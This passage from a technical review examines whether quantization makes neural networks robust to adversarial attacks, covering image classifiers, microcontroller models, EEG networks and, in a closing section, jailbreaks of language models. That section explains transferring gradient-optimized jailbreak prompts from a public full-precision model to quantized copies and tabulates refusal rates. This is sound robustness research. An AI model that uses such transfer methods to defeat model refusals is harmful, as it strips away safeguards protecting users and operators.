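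LSQ did better under FGSM and PGD than under AutoAttack, where it was vulnerable, so testing only with the first two attacks would have overstated its robustness. AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples, particularly when every gradient it follows passes through the same rounding, so part of the small-budget gain that remains may still come from gradient masking.

Even if the gain is real, it has limited value as a defense, because an attacker can go beyond a change of 1 and a change of 8 is still hardly visible. This may also be why reviews are inconclusive. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that quantization without adversarial training helped in one study and hurt in another, by Lin and colleagues.

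A transfer attack does not use the quantized network's gradients. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) rounded the features at one of four points inside Wide ResNets and attacked the networks with transferred PGD examples. At a test budget of 4, a network adversarially trained at a budget of 8 kept 71.81% accuracy without rounding and between 71.63% and 71.80% with it, while an ordinary network kept 0.00% either way. At a test budget of 2, the ordinary network kept 2.43% without rounding and between 2.36% and 2.44% with it. There is no sign of a defense in these results, though the networks were not trained with the rounding in place, and coarser rounding might have had more effect.

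Rounding helps even less against a patch attack, which can change a small region of the image by any amount. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) tests networks of 2 to 32 bits against such patches, using QADT-R, a defense that trains the networks on them. At 2 bits, QADT-R cut the attack's success rate by over 50% compared with DWQ, the random-precision defense from *Double-Win Quant*. The success rate rose by only 1.6% on patches with structures that did not appear in training. All the networks in the comparison had the same low precision, so the protection came from the training.

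### Attacks on 8-bit devices

Most engineers choose 8 bits, and their networks often run on microcontrollers that only handle integers. In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto attacked such networks and concluded that they resist some attacks better than full-precision versions do. *Breaking TinyML* reprints Costa and Pinto's CIFAR-10 figures next to those of a new attack on the same type of network. The table gives the accuracy that remains under attack.

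| Attack | What the attacker observes | 32 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| ZOO | Class scores | 24.7% | 87.5% |
| Square Attack, $L_\infty$ | Class scores | 6.1% | 82.3% |
| Square Attack, $L_2$ | Class scores | 47.3% | 67.8% |
| Boundary Attack | Predicted label | 7.7% | 6.5% |
| GeoDA | Predicted label | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| New attack, PGD on a surrogate | Predicted label | 40.2% | 38.0% |

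The 8-bit network looks robust only to attacks that use class scores. According to *Breaking TinyML*, Costa and Pinto attribute this to the estimated slope being either zero or enormous, which is much like the earlier explanation for ZOO's failure on low-bit networks.

Rounding the scores may matter just as much. If a device reports probabilities in 8 bits, the levels are about 0.004 apart, so a fall in the winning probability from 0.9999 to 0.999 disappears and Square Attack rejects a useful step. The apparent robustness would then come from the rounded scores the attacker sees rather than from how the network classifies images.

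The attacks that use only labels support this, since they succeed about equally often at both precisions. But they need larger changes at 8 bits. The Boundary Attack's largest change to a pixel value was about 0.08 at 8 bits, compared with 0.01 at full precision, or roughly 20 and 3 on the 0–255 scale. So these results alone don't show that the 8-bit network is easy to fool within the usual budget of 8 on that scale.

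The new attack in *Breaking TinyML* stays within that budget. The attacker submits 50,000 images to the device, records only the predicted labels, and trains a full-precision ResNet-50 to imitate them. This surrogate agreed with the 8-bit network on about 83% of images. The attacker then runs PGD on the surrogate and submits the resulting adversarial images to the device. Accuracy fell by 47.3 points at 8 bits and by 44.6 points at full precision. On the fastest of three microcontrollers, collecting the labels would take half an hour, compared with 9.3 hours of queries for the $L_\infty$ Square Attack.

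*Breaking TinyML* treats this as evidence that quantized hardware has its own weaknesses and needs attacks designed for it. More research on devices is reasonable, because owners can rarely update them and an attacker who copies one model could design a sticker that works on every unit sold. But the surrogate attack does nearly equal damage at both precisions, which suggests that it exploits a weakness the two networks share rather than one specific to quantization. It beats the score-based attacks at 8 bits because those attacks lose their signal there. The comparison with the $L_\infty$ Square Attack is also uneven, since that attack changed pixel values by only about 0.01, against 0.03 for the surrogate attack.

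None of these tests tightly bounds the 8-bit network's accuracy at a budget of 8. The 38% figure is loose because a surrogate that disagrees with its target on one image in six will miss many adversarial examples. Li and colleagues' ResNet-20 is probably a better guide. With 8 bits and ordinary training, its accuracy fell to 0.00% under PGD that used its own gradients.

The surrogate attack was much weaker on Visual Wake Words, a task of deciding whether a photograph contains a person. FGSM examples lowered accuracy by 12.7 points at 8 bits and 11.0 at full precision. PGD examples lowered it by 10.4 points at 8 bits and 12.1 at full precision. These differences are small, and the precision that lost more accuracy changed with the attack, so the results don't favour either one.

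### Transfer in both directions

*AERIAL* has the most careful comparison at 8 bits. Its networks predict which of four movements a person is imagining from electrical recordings of the brain. The tests cover nine people, with three training runs per network, and PGD takes 20 steps from each of five random starts. Direct attacks left EEGNet, one of the two architectures, with between 22.5% and 22.9% accuracy at every precision, and adversarial examples made on the full-precision network left the 8-bit networks in the same range. Examples made on the 8-bit networks left the full-precision network at 22.92% for post-training quantization and 22.89% for quantization-aware training, compared with 22.83% under direct attack.

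The two directions of transfer rule out different explanations. If rounding had masked the 8-bit network's gradients, transferred examples would fool it more often than a direct attack would, as Lin and colleagues saw with tanh activations. Examples made on the 8-bit network would also rarely fool other networks, as with Bernhard and colleagues' fully binary network.

If the 8-bit network instead really had fewer adversarial examples, its gradients would be useful for attacks, but many examples made on the full-precision network would fail on it. *AERIAL* shows neither this pattern nor the previous one, so the 8-bit networks seem to have useful gradients and nearly the same weaknesses as the full-precision networks.

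*AERIAL* summarizes this as transfer efficiency, the accuracy a network loses to adversarial examples made on another network divided by the accuracy it loses to a direct attack. A value of 1 means that the transferred examples work as well as a direct attack. For examples transferred from full precision to 8-bit post-training quantization, the value is $(57.42 - 22.78)/(57.42 - 22.57) = 0.994$. In the other direction it is 0.997.

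Results from a pruned network show that transfer efficiency can detect a difference between networks. EEGNet, retrained after half its weights were removed, had 23.60% accuracy under direct PGD, about the same as before, but transfer efficiency fell to 0.963 in one direction and 0.928 in the other. The second architecture, ShallowConvNet, had 42.39% accuracy at full precision and 42.08% at 8 bits under direct attack, so the agreement between precisions isn't limited to EEGNet.

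Agreement in both directions doesn't rule out a saturated softmax in both networks. If the full-precision network had one, the 8-bit copy would inherit it, both attacks would miss the same adversarial examples, and the figures would match. *AERIAL* used only FGSM and PGD, with no gradient-free attack. In a pilot, 10, 20 and 50 steps gave the same result, which makes an unfinished search less likely but doesn't exclude saturation. The possibility of saturation matters less for comparing precisions than it would for a claim of robustness, because nobody is claiming that these networks are safe.

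Because the attacks ran on simulated 8-bit arithmetic, *AERIAL* also reports a test on a physical Jetson Orin Nano. The simulated and deployed versions of EEGNet made the same prediction on 97.42% of clean inputs and 97.84% of attacked ones. In a single training run, accuracy under PGD was 27.58% in simulation and 27.78% on the device. The device kept some operations in full precision, and 8-bit EEGNet ran 2.09 times slower there than the original, so quantization did not make this network more robust or faster.

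### Language models

Attackers also use jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Some attackers use the model's gradients to choose which words to add to the prompt. If the full-precision model is public, an attacker can compute those gradients on it and try the resulting prompt on a quantized copy, so gradient masking in the copy would not hinder the attack.

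*Securing LLMs in the Wild* goes further, claiming that such transferred attacks often succeed more against quantized models than against unquantized ones. The support for this is weak. The transfer work it cites, by Yang, Lin and colleagues, is about quantizing the model on which the attacker prepares the examples, and doesn't establish that quantized targets are easier to fool. In the tests on images and brain signals above, transferred examples did about equal damage at both precisions. The paper also claims that rounding can amplify a perturbation into a jailbreak, but one of its two references for this concerns fault injection, which corrupts the model rather than the prompt.

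The survey also has its own measurements of how often small language models resisted jailbreaks:

| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 100% |
| granite-4.1-3b | 90% | 100% |
| gemma-2-2b-it | 90% | 80% |
| Llama-3.2 | 80% | 80% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 20% | 30% |

Two models improved with quantization, one got worse and two stayed the same. Every score is a multiple of 10, which suggests a small set of prompts, so a change of 10 points may come from a single prompt. Scores differ far more between models than between precisions.

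Few studies seem to have run gradient-based prompt attacks on the same language model at several precisions. A useful study would copy *AERIAL*'s design, optimizing prompts separately on the full-precision and 4-bit versions and then testing each set on both.
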